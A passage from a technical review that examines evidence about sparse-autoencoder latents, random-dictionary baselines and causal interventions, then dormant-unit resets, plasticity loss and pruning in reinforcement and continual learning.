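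No single random dictionary matched the fully trained one on everything. On Gemma, the frozen decoder came closest at probing, with a score of 0.69, but did poorly at editing. The soft-frozen decoder came closest at editing, with 0.73, but was worse than the frozen decoder at probing. When the classifier could use five latents, the fully trained dictionary reached 0.85, the frozen decoder 0.80, and the other two random dictionaries about 0.73. Across 30 comparisons, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better at explaining variance in all of them, at probing in 21, and at editing in 20. With only three seeds per dictionary, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

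Labelling and probing, the usual evidence, depend only on when a latent fires, so they would be unlikely to reveal that a rescue method had tilted a latent's decoder vector. With a frozen decoder, each latent adds an arbitrary direction to the reconstruction, yet the probing score barely falls.

At most about 1% of latents in these dictionaries were dead, so the experiment provides evidence about the tests, not about revived latents. Korznikov and colleagues similarly limit their conclusion, describing their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new method and comparing the scores one metric at a time.

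### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to full training on editing and reconstruction, so it matters how much it could learn. Its vectors start out almost unrelated to any particular feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed one has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48$, or about 0.02. The largest of 73,728 such values is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above zero, or $4.3/48 \approx 0.09$.

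Training can then turn this best-placed vector towards the feature until its similarity with its starting value falls to 0.8. Let $s$ be the starting vector, $f$ the feature, and $u$ the unit vector perpendicular to $s$ that points towards $f$. The closest the latent can get is

$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,u, \qquad d\cdot f = 0.8\times 0.09 + 0.6\times\sqrt{1-0.09^2} \approx 0.67.$$

The vector starts 85 degrees from the feature, turns by 37 degrees, and ends 48 degrees away. Even a vector that starts perpendicular to the feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 by turning that far, so almost any latent could come fairly close to almost any feature.

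Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any latent is below $10^{-315}$, which is correct for an exact match. But a similarity of 0.67 is about 32 standard deviations above what a random direction would have, so the soft-frozen decoder can learn a rough version of a feature. This makes it a poor substitute for a random dictionary, but a good one for a dictionary whose directions are all somewhat wrong.

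Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits on the same Gemma layer. The second column below shows the result of the calculation above for each limit. All the dictionaries start from uniformly random directions, unlike the frozen decoder in the earlier table, whose random vectors have the same covariance as real activations.

| Lowest similarity to start | Best similarity to a given feature | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
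|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The editing score is still 0.68 when no latent can have a similarity above about 0.40 with a typical feature, possibly because a RAVEL edit changes many latents at once. Suppose 16 latents each have a similarity of 0.31 with a feature and otherwise point in unrelated directions. Their sum has a component of $16\times 0.31 \approx 5.0$ along the feature and about $\sqrt{16}\times 0.95 = 3.8$ in other directions, so its similarity with the feature is about 0.8. A group of latents can therefore support a precise edit even if none of them is close to the feature, so a good editing score doesn't show that any one latent has the right direction.

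### Do latents stay near their starting point?

Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen baseline because of how a JumpReLU dictionary behaved in ordinary training. After 5% of training, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder vectors had turned little from their random starting values. After 10%, their similarities to those starting values were still concentrated around 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have confirmed it, that sparse autoencoders may be in a "lazy training" regime, in which small adjustments to many random directions account for most of the performance.

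If the hypothesis is right, the direction a rescue method gives a latent could persist. In the earlier example, resampling copied the activation (3,1) into a latent, which put it 72 degrees from the missing feature, (0,1). If the latent could turn by only 37 degrees, it would end up 35 degrees from the feature. A latent initialized from the residual, (0.5,1), would start only 27 degrees away, so it could reach the feature.

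However, the measurements cover only the first 50 million of 500 million tokens, and two other results suggest that many latents later move further. Imposing the 0.8 limit on decoder vectors reduced the variance explained from 85% to 79%, which would not have happened if the vectors normally stayed within that limit.

Agreement between seeds also counts against strong persistence. Suppose two latents from different runs start as unrelated vectors and turn towards the same feature as far as the soft-frozen decoder allows. Each reaches a similarity of 0.67 with the feature, but the remaining parts of their vectors are still unrelated. Their similarity with each other is then only about $0.67^2 \approx 0.45$, or about 0.5 for a dictionary the size of those Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2. They required 0.7 for a match, and about half or more of the latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries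 matched in nearly every run. Those latents must have turned much further than the soft-frozen decoder allows.

Persistence is more plausible for latents that don't return in new runs and for those that revive late. A latent that revives with 50 million tokens left will get about as much further training as the latents in these early measurements had received. It also joins a dictionary that already reconstructs well, so the remaining error may change its direction less. Comparing each revived latent's final direction with its direction at revival would test this directly.

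### Dictionaries trained on random models

Another control trains the dictionary as usual but randomises the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each trained weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, though in some versions they kept the trained token embeddings. They also used Pythia models saved before any training. Finally, they fed a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so the same word had no consistent representation.

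For each dictionary, a language model wrote explanations of 100 latents and then judged whether the tokens marked in a text activated the latent. Scores for the random models were close to those for trained models, and both were much higher than those for the control with random token vectors. Reconstruction was also broadly similar between random and trained models.

A random network can produce interpretable latents because it preserves some structure in its input. Suppose an input is $x = Dz + \epsilon$, a sum of a few directions plus noise. Multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

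$$Wx = (WD)z + W\epsilon,$$

which is again a sum of a few directions with the same coefficients. The layers of a real network also apply nonlinear functions, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random layers could make their inputs look even sparser. A dictionary trained on a random model can therefore find latents that detect words, although the model has learned nothing about them.

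The presence claim can be true of such a latent, because the activations contain information about the word. But neither the latent nor its label is evidence about learned computation. Similarly, a rescue method could revive a latent that detects a regularity in the text, and the latent would score well even if the model didn't use that regularity.

Critics mainly attributed this result to the score. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that single-token latents explain the similarity, since "activates on this token" is the easiest kind of explanation to test. The commenter noted that all three latents the paper sampled from random models were of this kind, and that Anthropic had run a similar control on a one-layer model in 2023. Anthropic could make little sense of what its dictionary learned from random weights, apart from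 single-token latents.

Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this reply. They calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract latents, while in random models it stayed low. They also say they are not claiming that sparse autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones. The average interpretability score misses differences between trained and random models that other measurements can detect. Seed stability, for example, fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights.

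### Why an effect does not identify a unit

To test the use claim, researchers intervene on the model. They can delete a latent's contribution by replacing the activation $x$ with $x - z_i d_i$, or steer the model by replacing it with $x + c\,d_i$. Let $y$ be some measure of the output, such as the model's preference for one word over another, and $g$ its gradient with respect to $x$. A small amount of steering changes the output by

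$$\Delta y \approx c\; g\cdot d_i.$$

If intervening along $d_i$ has a larger and more specific effect than intervening along a suitable random direction, later computation depends on something along $d_i$. But any direction not perpendicular to $g$ has some effect, even if it is a mixture of features.

A mixture can have a larger effect than either of the true features it combines. Suppose the output rises by 2 for each unit of "date" and by 1 for each unit of "obligation", and the two directions are perpendicular. A merged "deadline" latent along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ then raises the output by $3/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.1$ per unit. A researcher who ranked the three directions by steering effect would put the merged latent first.

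When effects are small, the effect of steering along "date plus obligation" is also the sum of the effects of steering along each separately. The same is true of any other pair of perpendicular directions in that plane, so only nonlinear responses could provide evidence that the model itself uses one particular pair. For example, a later unit might switch on at a certain amount of "date" regardless of the amount of "obligation".

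In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show that searching for large effects can give misleading results in experiments that copy part of a model's activation from one input to another. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one learned direction from the final layer moved the model's judgement of a film review about three times as far as copying the whole activation. Since small effects add up, the rest of the activation must have pushed the judgement back by about twice the whole activation's effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to reproduce that effect instead of rewarding it for larger ones.

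A sparse autoencoder's loss doesn't measure how interventions affect the output, so neither ordinary training nor AuxK selects for inflated effects. But a researcher who searches tens of thousands of latents for the largest effects does select for inflated ones.

#### Effects through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also work through parts of the model that are normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an example with three hidden units. Unit C carries the input to the output. Unit A receives the input but isn't connected to the output, and unit B is connected to the output but is always zero.

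Suppose A and C both equal the input, and the output weights are 2 for B and 1 for C. Switching to an input that is larger by $\delta$ changes the three units by $(\delta, 0, \delta)$. Copying only the part of this change along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ adds

$$\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2},\ \tfrac{\delta}{2},\ 0\right)$$

to the activations. B is now active, and the output changes by $2\times\delta/2 = \delta$, exactly as if the researcher had changed C. The experiment appears to find a direction that carries the input, although the model never uses this route.

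This example also shows the difficulty of the own-unit claim. Rotating the hidden layer's coordinates describes the same network differently: the misleading direction now carries the input, and of the other two directions, one is disconnected and one is dormant. Calling the original effect an illusion therefore assumes that A, B and C are the network's real units. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that researchers also disagree about whether a dormant pathway explains the first case in a real model to which the idea was applied.

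Steering with a latent carries more of this risk than deleting its contribution, because strong steering can push activations to values that ordinary text never produces.

### Choosing a fair comparison

*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) warns against judging a feature's effect only by comparison with uniformly random directions. Such a direction is almost perpendicular to the region where real activations lie, so it might disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the feature. As a second control, the paper uses the decoder vectors of 20 other live latents from the same dictionary, applied at the same positions and strength.

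The strength of the intervention also matters. One comparison in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses 50 random directions and a push of length 1,000, on a model whose activations averaged 1,577 in length over the prompt. A push that large could change the output whatever its direction, or nearly so. The paper warns that a label may correctly describe when a latent fires without describing what its direction does.

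Neither kind of control fits a revived latent perfectly. A resampled latent starts as a copy of an input, and AuxK builds a latent's direction from residuals, so both reflect the geometry of the data before they have learned any feature. That geometry can matter a great deal. When Korznikov and colleagues gave their frozen decoder the covariance of real activations, it explained 57% of the variance instead of 43%. A fairer control would steer with raw inputs or residuals, scaled to the same length. If a revived latent's effect were no more specific than theirs, it would be poor evidence that the latent had learned a feature.

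Even a fair comparison may support only a modest claim. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for latents in Gemma 3 models that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They removed latents that mostly tracked the prompt format, the answer letters or similar artefacts, and compared the rest with randomly chosen active latents. Intervening on latents taken from the question and the answer options shifted the model's preference more than intervening on the controls did, and corrected more wrong answers. But the interventions rarely changed the answer, and the direction of their effect varied with prompt wording and answer order. It would therefore be wrong to label these latents "causes errors", although they do influence the output.

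Filtering can also make a method look better than it is. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on steering vectors and kept only the directions that passed an interpretability filter. As a control, it put randomly selected steering vectors through the same filter. Across all the model and layer combinations tested, 36 of the autoencoder's directions and 13 of the random vectors passed. Random vectors passed in only some of the combinations, but where they did, they usually beat the simpler baseline too, so the filter accounts for part of the method's success. A study of revived latents that reports only the most interpretable ones would have the same problem.

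### Dense latents as a test case

Dense latents, which fire on more than a tenth of tokens, are a useful test case because many researchers suspected that training had created them. When Sun and colleagues deleted the dense latents' subspace and retrained, few dense latents returned. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B. They also found that longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents, as it might have if these latents were just undertrained.

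Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors, like the opposing pairs that Nelson and colleagues attribute to activations that can't be negative. Each pair apparently represents the two directions along a single line. The pattern appeared in TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries, and on GPT-2 and Gemma.

The strongest causal evidence concerns latents aligned with directions that barely affect which tokens the model favours. Sun and colleagues deleted each of these directions from the activations and measured the change in the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions. Some deletions changed the entropy much more than deleting any of 50 randomly chosen latents did. The effect became much smaller when they held fixed the scaling factor that the model applies before its final output. This is better evidence for the use claim than an effect alone, because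 it shows how the direction affects the output.

Another experiment showed that a latent can have a real effect on a model's output without having a stable meaning. Sun and colleagues steered Gemma with pairs of opposite latents from its middle layers. A language model judged which latent the generated text matched, using examples of what had activated each one. The judge found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same document, compared with 53 to 80% when they came from other documents. The latents may track whichever topic is current in a document, so a label taken from one text would fail in another.

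Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some combine several sparse features and note that the others may span the right subspace without matching the model's own directions. Their retraining test cannot show whether a latent matches those directions. If a dictionary had merged "date" and "obligation" into one latent, deleting the plane containing both features would prevent the merged latent from returning, but it would also prevent latents for the two true features from appearing. Applied to revived latents, the test could show that they depend on something in the activations, but not that reviving them left their directions undistorted.

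### Effects that exist only in the dictionary

Researchers also study how editing one latent changes the latents of a dictionary at the next layer, but that dictionary can create part of the apparent effect. Li found that deleting one latent changed which latents the next TopK dictionary selected in 74 to 89% of cases, across five public pairs of dictionaries. A latent just below the cutoff has an activation of zero, so a tiny increase that lifts it over the cutoff can make its activation jump. In cases where the selection changed, latents that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84% of the change in the next dictionary, measured by squared activation. In a ReLU dictionary, where activations rise gradually from zero, latents that switched on or off accounted for 5% of the change.

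Much of this change has no counterpart in the language model. When Li converted the activations of the entering and leaving latents back into the model's activation space, the result was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own change. A change in the residual cancelled the excess.

Attribution graphs, which predict such effects between latents, normally assume that the same latents stay selected. When Li allowed the selection to change, the typical error in predicting the next dictionary's activations fell from 0.74 to 0.12 of the true change. But on a test of subject–verb agreement, the new graph predicted the model's behaviour less accurately than the ordinary one. When Li wrote the predicted activations back into the model and left the residual unchanged, the average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The test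 covered one task and one pair of dictionaries.

A revived latent may switch on after an edit because of the TopK cutoff rather than a new step in the model's computation. AuxK could make this more common if it leaves many latents just below the cutoff, though Li did not track which latents AuxK had revived. Measuring the edit's effect on the model's own output avoids this problem, since the output does not depend on which latents the next dictionary selects.

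## Resetting units in reinforcement learning and continual learning

Resetting a dormant unit in a reinforcement learning agent changes the network under study, unlike reviving a dead latent. Resetting units also changes the network in continual learning, where a network learns tasks in sequence.

### The dormancy score

Sokar and colleagues compare each unit's activity with the average for its layer. In a layer of $H$ units, where $h_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on input $x$, the unit's score is

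$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|}.$$

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. Here is the calculation for a layer of four units, whose average activation is 2:

| Unit | Average activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 2.00 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.50 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Sokar and colleagues write that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but under their formula the scores average 1, so the four scores here sum to 4. Unit D is dormant at a threshold of 0.1, which they used in most experiments, but not at 0.025, which they used for agents with default settings.

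Because the score is relative, a unit can become dormant without changing. If A's average activation rose to 40, the layer's average would be 11, and C's score would fall from 0.45 to 0.08. The score also doesn't reflect how a unit's activity is spread over inputs. D might have an activation of 0.1 on every screen of a game, or 5 on one screen in 50 and zero on the rest. In the second case, it could be detecting something rare and important.

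### What ReDo writes into a unit

Sokar and colleagues' method, ReDo, recycles dormant units during training:

1. Every 1,000 steps, it estimates the scores from a batch of 64 inputs.
2. It gives each dormant unit new incoming weights, drawn at random from the distribution used at the start of training.
3. It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero.
4. Ordinary training continues.

The network's output barely changes at the moment of the reset, because a dormant unit contributes little on average. Unit $k$ in the next layer receives $\sum_i v_{ik}h_i(x)$, where $v_{ik}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $k$. If all these weights are 0.5, A contributes 2 on average and D contributes 0.05. Setting D's outgoing weights to zero removes that 0.05 and prevents D's new random incoming weights from affecting the output. If D was always silent, the output doesn't change at all, but if D fired on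 one screen in 50, unit $k$ loses an input of 2.5 on that screen.

The zero outgoing weights also determine how the unit starts to learn. Let $\delta_k$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of unit $k$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_{ik}} = \delta_k h_i(x), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i} = \sum_k v_{ik}\,\delta_k .$$

Immediately after the reset, the second expression is zero, so the incoming weights stay fixed while the outgoing weights change whenever the unit fires. Training therefore first adjusts how the network uses a random detector, and then begins to change what the unit detects.

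A unit recycled by ReDo starts with random incoming weights that hold no information about the game, so anything it comes to represent must come from later training. The random start can still influence which of several useful features the unit learns. Resampling in a sparse autoencoder instead copies a badly reconstructed input into the latent's weights, so the latent starts with content from the data.

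### How well ReDo works

Sokar and colleagues tested ReDo mainly on DQN, an agent that estimates the future reward of each possible action. They trained it on 17 Atari games, with five random seeds each. DQN stores its past experience and can train on it repeatedly. When they increased the training updates per game step from 0.25 to 2, ordinary DQN's scores collapsed, but DQN with ReDo improved. With ReDo, an agent that played a quarter as many frames but trained four times as much on each scored nearly as well as with the default settings.

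Performance collapsed when randomly chosen units or the most active ones were recycled instead of dormant ones. Recycling also has to leave the network's output nearly unchanged, since giving the recycled units random outgoing weights led to lower scores than setting those weights to zero. Making the network two or four times as wide helped only slightly, and the share of dormant units stayed about the same.

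ReDo did not improve another agent, SAC, on simulated walking tasks, although it avoided the drop in performance that other resets caused in most cases. Sokar and colleagues suggest that the standard network was larger than those tasks required. With a network half as wide, the average return on one task was 4,472 with ReDo (reported spread 648) and 3,964 without it (953). Both spreads are larger than the difference between the averages.

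Deleting dormant units had not affected the agents' performance, but those units were completely silent. ReDo usually resets any unit with a dormancy score up to 0.1, which can include units that are still weakly active. The better Atari scores suggest that the agents lost little of value overall, but they could still have lost a detector for some rare event.

### Continual backpropagation

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, introduced a method that replaces units at a steady rate, whether or not any are dormant. Continual backpropagation ranks units by a utility, updated at each training step:

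$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k |v_{ik}|, \qquad \eta = 0.99.$$

This measure includes the outgoing weights, so it can select a different unit than ReDo does. Suppose the absolute values of the outgoing weights sum to 1 for A, 1 for B, 0.1 for C and 2 for D. The units' long-run utilities are then about 4, 3, 0.09 and 0.2. ReDo would reset D because it is the least active, while continual backpropagation would replace C because it has little effect on the next layer.

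The new unit gets random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, as in ReDo. Its utility therefore starts at zero, so the method protects it for a set number of updates to keep it from being replaced again immediately. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units had a replacement rate of $10^{-5}$ per update, or about one new unit every 200 updates. Because $\eta$ is 0.99, the utility mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. The method can therefore replace a unit that mattered only for an earlier task, and Dohare and colleagues say that the method doesn't address forgetting.

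Continual backpropagation was tested on thousands of tasks in which a network had to distinguish two kinds of image, such as cats and houses. Ordinary networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear classifier, or worse. Continual backpropagation maintained its performance over 5,000 tasks. On the last task, it reached its best accuracy in about 10 passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a network restarted from random weights. The units it kept must therefore have contained something useful for new tasks.

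The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. With standard PPO, the ant improved for about 3 million steps, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, and most of the network's units were dormant by the end of the experiment. With continual backpropagation, the ant kept improving throughout the 50 million steps, and the network had few dormant units.

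Replacing units accounts for only part of that difference. The successful version also used a penalty on large weights and different optimiser settings. These two changes alone prevented much of the decline. Adding continual backpropagation improved the result further and allowed a penalty one tenth as strong.

In a preliminary comparison on the ant task, ReDo with the weight penalty did much better than standard PPO but worse than the penalty alone. Sokar and colleagues had found that the two ways of selecting units gave similar results on Atari when both recycled the same number of units on the same schedule. The benefit of resetting units therefore seems to depend on the task, the agent and how often resets happen.

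### Resetting whole layers

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) reset whole layers, including their active units, to correct overfitting to early experience. An agent that trained too heavily on its first data could fail at a walking task because it could no longer learn from its stored experience. A fresh network given the same experience learned quickly.

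Their method periodically gives the last few layers new random weights and keeps the stored experience. They applied it to three agents. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, using the best settings found for each version:

| Agent | Part reset | Interval in steps | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari games | Last of 5 layers | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
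| SAC, simulated bodies | Whole network | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated bodies seen as images | Last 3 of 7 layers | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

Performance drops after each reset and usually recovers quickly if the agent keeps its stored experience. Nikishin and colleagues suspect that Atari agents need to keep their earlier layers because these contain much of what the agent has learned about the images. SAC can relearn everything in the simulated tasks, where it receives the body's state directly.

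The weights in SAC after its last reset were learned entirely since then. Earlier versions of the network still affect them, because those versions collected much of the training data. The improvement from resetting doesn't show that dormant units caused the original problem, because the reset also replaced active units and changed the size of the weights.

### Shrink and perturb

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) studied networks that continue training when new data arrive. They trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it. The classifier reached 51.7% accuracy on new images, compared with 56.2% for a network trained on all the data from a random start. With another optimiser, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%.

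Their remedy multiplies every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and adds random noise. A variant in *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) mixes the old weights with a fresh set:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = 0.4\,\theta_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,\theta_{\text{random}}.$$

Ash and Adams show that shrinking the weights preserves what a simple ReLU classifier has learned. In a classifier with three layers of weights and no biases, multiplying all the weights by 0.4 multiplies every output by $0.4^3 = 0.064$. The largest output stays the largest, so the classifier gives the same answer with less confidence.

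The noise only slightly changes what each unit detects. If a unit's old and random weight vectors have the same length and are perpendicular, the mixture turns the unit by about 14 degrees. Shrinking alone can't revive a dead unit that has no bias, because it doesn't change the sign of the unit's input, but the noise sometimes can. A unit revived this way may therefore keep most of its old direction, whereas ReDo discards the old incoming weights.

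### Neuroplastic Expansion

*Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2024) combines resets with growth. Its agents start with about a quarter of the full network's capacity. At regular intervals, the method adds the missing connections that have the largest gradients. It also removes silent units, gives them new random weights and makes them available for later growth. The agent's current errors therefore influence where the network grows, but the initial weights are random.

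The method did better than ReDo, layer resets and two other approaches on four of five simulated movement tasks. On a walking task with image input, removing dormant units raised the score from about 368 to 491. But changing the network so often caused forgetting, and some agents could no longer stand up after a fall. Liu and colleagues therefore made the agents return to the oldest quarter of their stored experience late in training. On the ant task, this raised the final score from 7,235 to 7,749 and reduced the spread between runs from 494 to 128.

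In agents trained on four different bodies in turn, the share of active units briefly rose when the body changed, probably because the inputs had changed. A unit can thus be dormant in one environment and respond in another, so resetting it may remove something the agent could have used later.

Starting with a sparse network may provide some of the benefit of resets. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large sparse agents kept learning without resets, while dense ones relied on them.

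### Does dormancy cause the loss of plasticity?

A network with silent units may still be able to learn if enough other units work. It may also stop learning for reasons unrelated to the silent units.

*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested several proposed causes of plasticity loss on 128 DQN agents, using tasks based on image classification. At regular intervals during training, the researchers measured plasticity by how well a copy of each network could learn ten random functions. Networks with more inactive units tended to have lower plasticity in some tasks and higher plasticity in others, and the correlations were weak. The paper concludes that such quantities do not robustly cause plasticity loss. The reversal counts against dormancy as a general explanation, though another difference between tasks could have hidden a real effect.

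The same paper describes a case in which the optimiser caused many units to die. The researchers trained a network to memorise random labels for images, then changed the labels. The gradients suddenly grew, but Adam's running average of squared gradients, which normally limits the size of its updates, adapted too slowly. The resulting updates were so large that they silenced most of the ReLU units, and the network failed on a task that a fresh network could learn. Changing Adam's settings prevented the collapse. The dead units may have kept the network from recovering, but they were not the original cause of the failure.

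Dohare and colleagues also report cases in which the number of dormant units did not track the loss of plasticity. On a long series of digit-recognition tasks, shrink and perturb almost completely prevented the loss of plasticity, though many units were still dead. Dropout, which randomly silences units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse without increasing the number of dead units. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the method that kept the most units active performed well on only one of the five movement tasks.

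#### Changing the number of live units

An experiment that changes the number of live units is more informative than a correlation. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) trained Atari agents whose first three layers kept their random starting weights. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that hardly changes, so the inputs to the next layer had a large mean relative to their variation, with a typical ratio of about 27.5. Simon and colleagues used this ratio, $\gamma$, to explain latents that start out dead.

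Subtracting the average screen kept 59 to 63 of the 64 units in the first trained layer alive, compared with 3 to 6 on the original screens. All of the agents then reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none did so within 50 million steps on the original screens. In Breakout, the subtraction also kept more units alive but did not clearly improve the scores. When Norton instead cut the learning rate of that layer to 1/49 in Breakout, 36 to 46 units survived rather than 9 to 26, but the agents scored lower.

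Neither change isolates the effect of live units, because subtracting the average also changed the size of the inputs, and a lower learning rate can slow learning by itself. Most comparisons also used a single run for each random encoder. Still, the Breakout results show that keeping more units alive is not enough to improve an agent. In earlier work, Norton's Pong agents reached expert play with only 3 to 8 live units, after much longer training.

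#### Other causes and other measures

Several papers support the view that plasticity loss has more than one cause. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) found that no earlier explanation, including inactive units, was sufficient in every setting it tested. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that dead units and growing weights can each cause it independently. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) instead attributes it to changes in the curvature of the loss function. *SingularClip* (2026) lists three mechanisms: dormant units, conflicting gradients from earlier tasks, and updates that become too small relative to the weights.

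The activity score can also select the wrong units. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* examined a newer agent with skip connections and layers that rescale their activations. ReDo missed many of this agent's units with small gradients and reset many with large ones. Scoring dormancy by gradients instead of activations improved results in newer architectures and worked about as well as ReDo in simple ones. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) reports that ReDo also worked better in groups of cooperating agents when it used another criterion to choose which units to reset.

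Dormancy is therefore one possible cause of lost plasticity, and it may matter most when few working units are left. In many networks it is partly or mainly a symptom of something else. An improvement after a reset doesn't show whether dormancy was a cause or a symptom, because resets also add randomness and can replace units that were still able to learn.

### What the revived units represent

The main studies of these methods measure scores, dormant units, the size of the weights and the rank of the representation, none of which shows what a revived unit responds to. In the most direct comparison, Sokar and colleagues measured the effective rank of DQN's last hidden layer, which has 512 units, in one Atari game. Averaged over five seeds, it was 449.2 without ReDo and 470.8 with it.

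ReDo made the layer's activity slightly more varied. But a unit with random incoming weights can add a new direction to that activity before it has learned anything, so a higher rank doesn't show that the revived units represent useful features. Rank also isn't a reliable measure of plasticity. In Dohare and colleagues' digit-recognition experiment, shrink and perturb gave a lower effective rank than ordinary training but preserved much more of the network's ability to learn.

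*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa et al., 2026) proves that a network can have a high rank and still be unable to learn a particular task. One network that fits the theorem has 100 hidden units and 100 possible inputs. Each of the first 98 inputs activates a different unit, the last two activate none, and all the output weights are zero. The effective rank is 98. But if the task is to output 1 for one of the last two inputs, -1 for the other and 0 for everything else, the gradient is zero for every weight.

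Only two of this network's 100 units are dead, so the share of dead units looks healthy too. Resetting those two would usually allow learning to start, because units with random incoming weights have a good chance of responding to at least one of the two inputs. The rank and the number of dead units are of little use for predicting what a reset will achieve unless one also knows which inputs the new task depends on.

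Researchers could study the revived units directly by recording which units they reset and when. At the end of training, they could test what those units detect, compare their incoming weights with the random values assigned at reset, and delete them to see whether the agent performs worse. Comparing revived units with similarly active units that were never reset would show whether the two groups represent different things.

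### An agent trained with and without resets

Suppose a researcher studies the network controlling a simulated ant, trained with continual backpropagation, and finds a unit that fires when the ant's left front foot touches the ground. The unit predicts contact accurately, and deleting it makes the ant stumble. For this ant, there is then good evidence both that the network represents foot contact and that it uses the unit to walk. It doesn't matter whether the method once replaced the unit, because the trained network now uses it.

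The researcher might go further and claim that PPO learns to detect foot contact in this environment. This is a claim about what training produces, and the ant trained with resets is weak evidence for it. If an ant trained with standard PPO for 50 million steps has no unit that detects foot contact, resets may have made the detector possible, or the standard ant may have learned one and lost it when its performance collapsed.

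Checking the standard ant for a contact detector after 3 million steps, when it walked best, would help to separate these explanations. If it had one, resets were not necessary for learning the detector, though they may have helped to preserve it. If it had none, the researcher would still need to train several ants with resets and several without, because different random seeds alone can produce different features. All the ants should have the same optimiser settings and weight penalty, so that resets are the only planned difference.

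Deleting only the revived units wouldn't reveal everything the resets changed. A simulated ant that can walk visits different places and positions from one that falls over immediately, so all the units in its network learn from different data. Resets can therefore change the features of units that were never reset. To separate out this effect, a researcher could train networks with and without resets on the same fixed set of recorded experience.

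Norton's work shows how easily a property of the training setup can be mistaken for a property of the environment. An earlier study by Norton found different numbers of live units in different games and treated the number as a measure of each game's complexity. But subtracting the average screen drastically changed the number in Pong, even though the game and the encoders were the same. Norton has since withdrawn the conclusion that ranking the games by these counts shows which are more complex.

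## Pruning and regrowing connections

The simplest way to prune a network, magnitude pruning, is to train it and then set the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. Multiplying the weights by a mask $m$, a list of ones and zeros, keeps the pruned weights at zero. Pruning usually lowers accuracy, so engineers then train the remaining weights further. A unit that loses all its incoming or outgoing connections stops contributing, even if nobody meant to remove it.

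After pruning a network, researchers can rewind the surviving weights to earlier values or regrow removed connections. Both change the network under study, as resetting an agent's units does. But it is unclear whether pruning uncovers structure the original network already had or imposes new structure.

### Rewinding and lottery tickets

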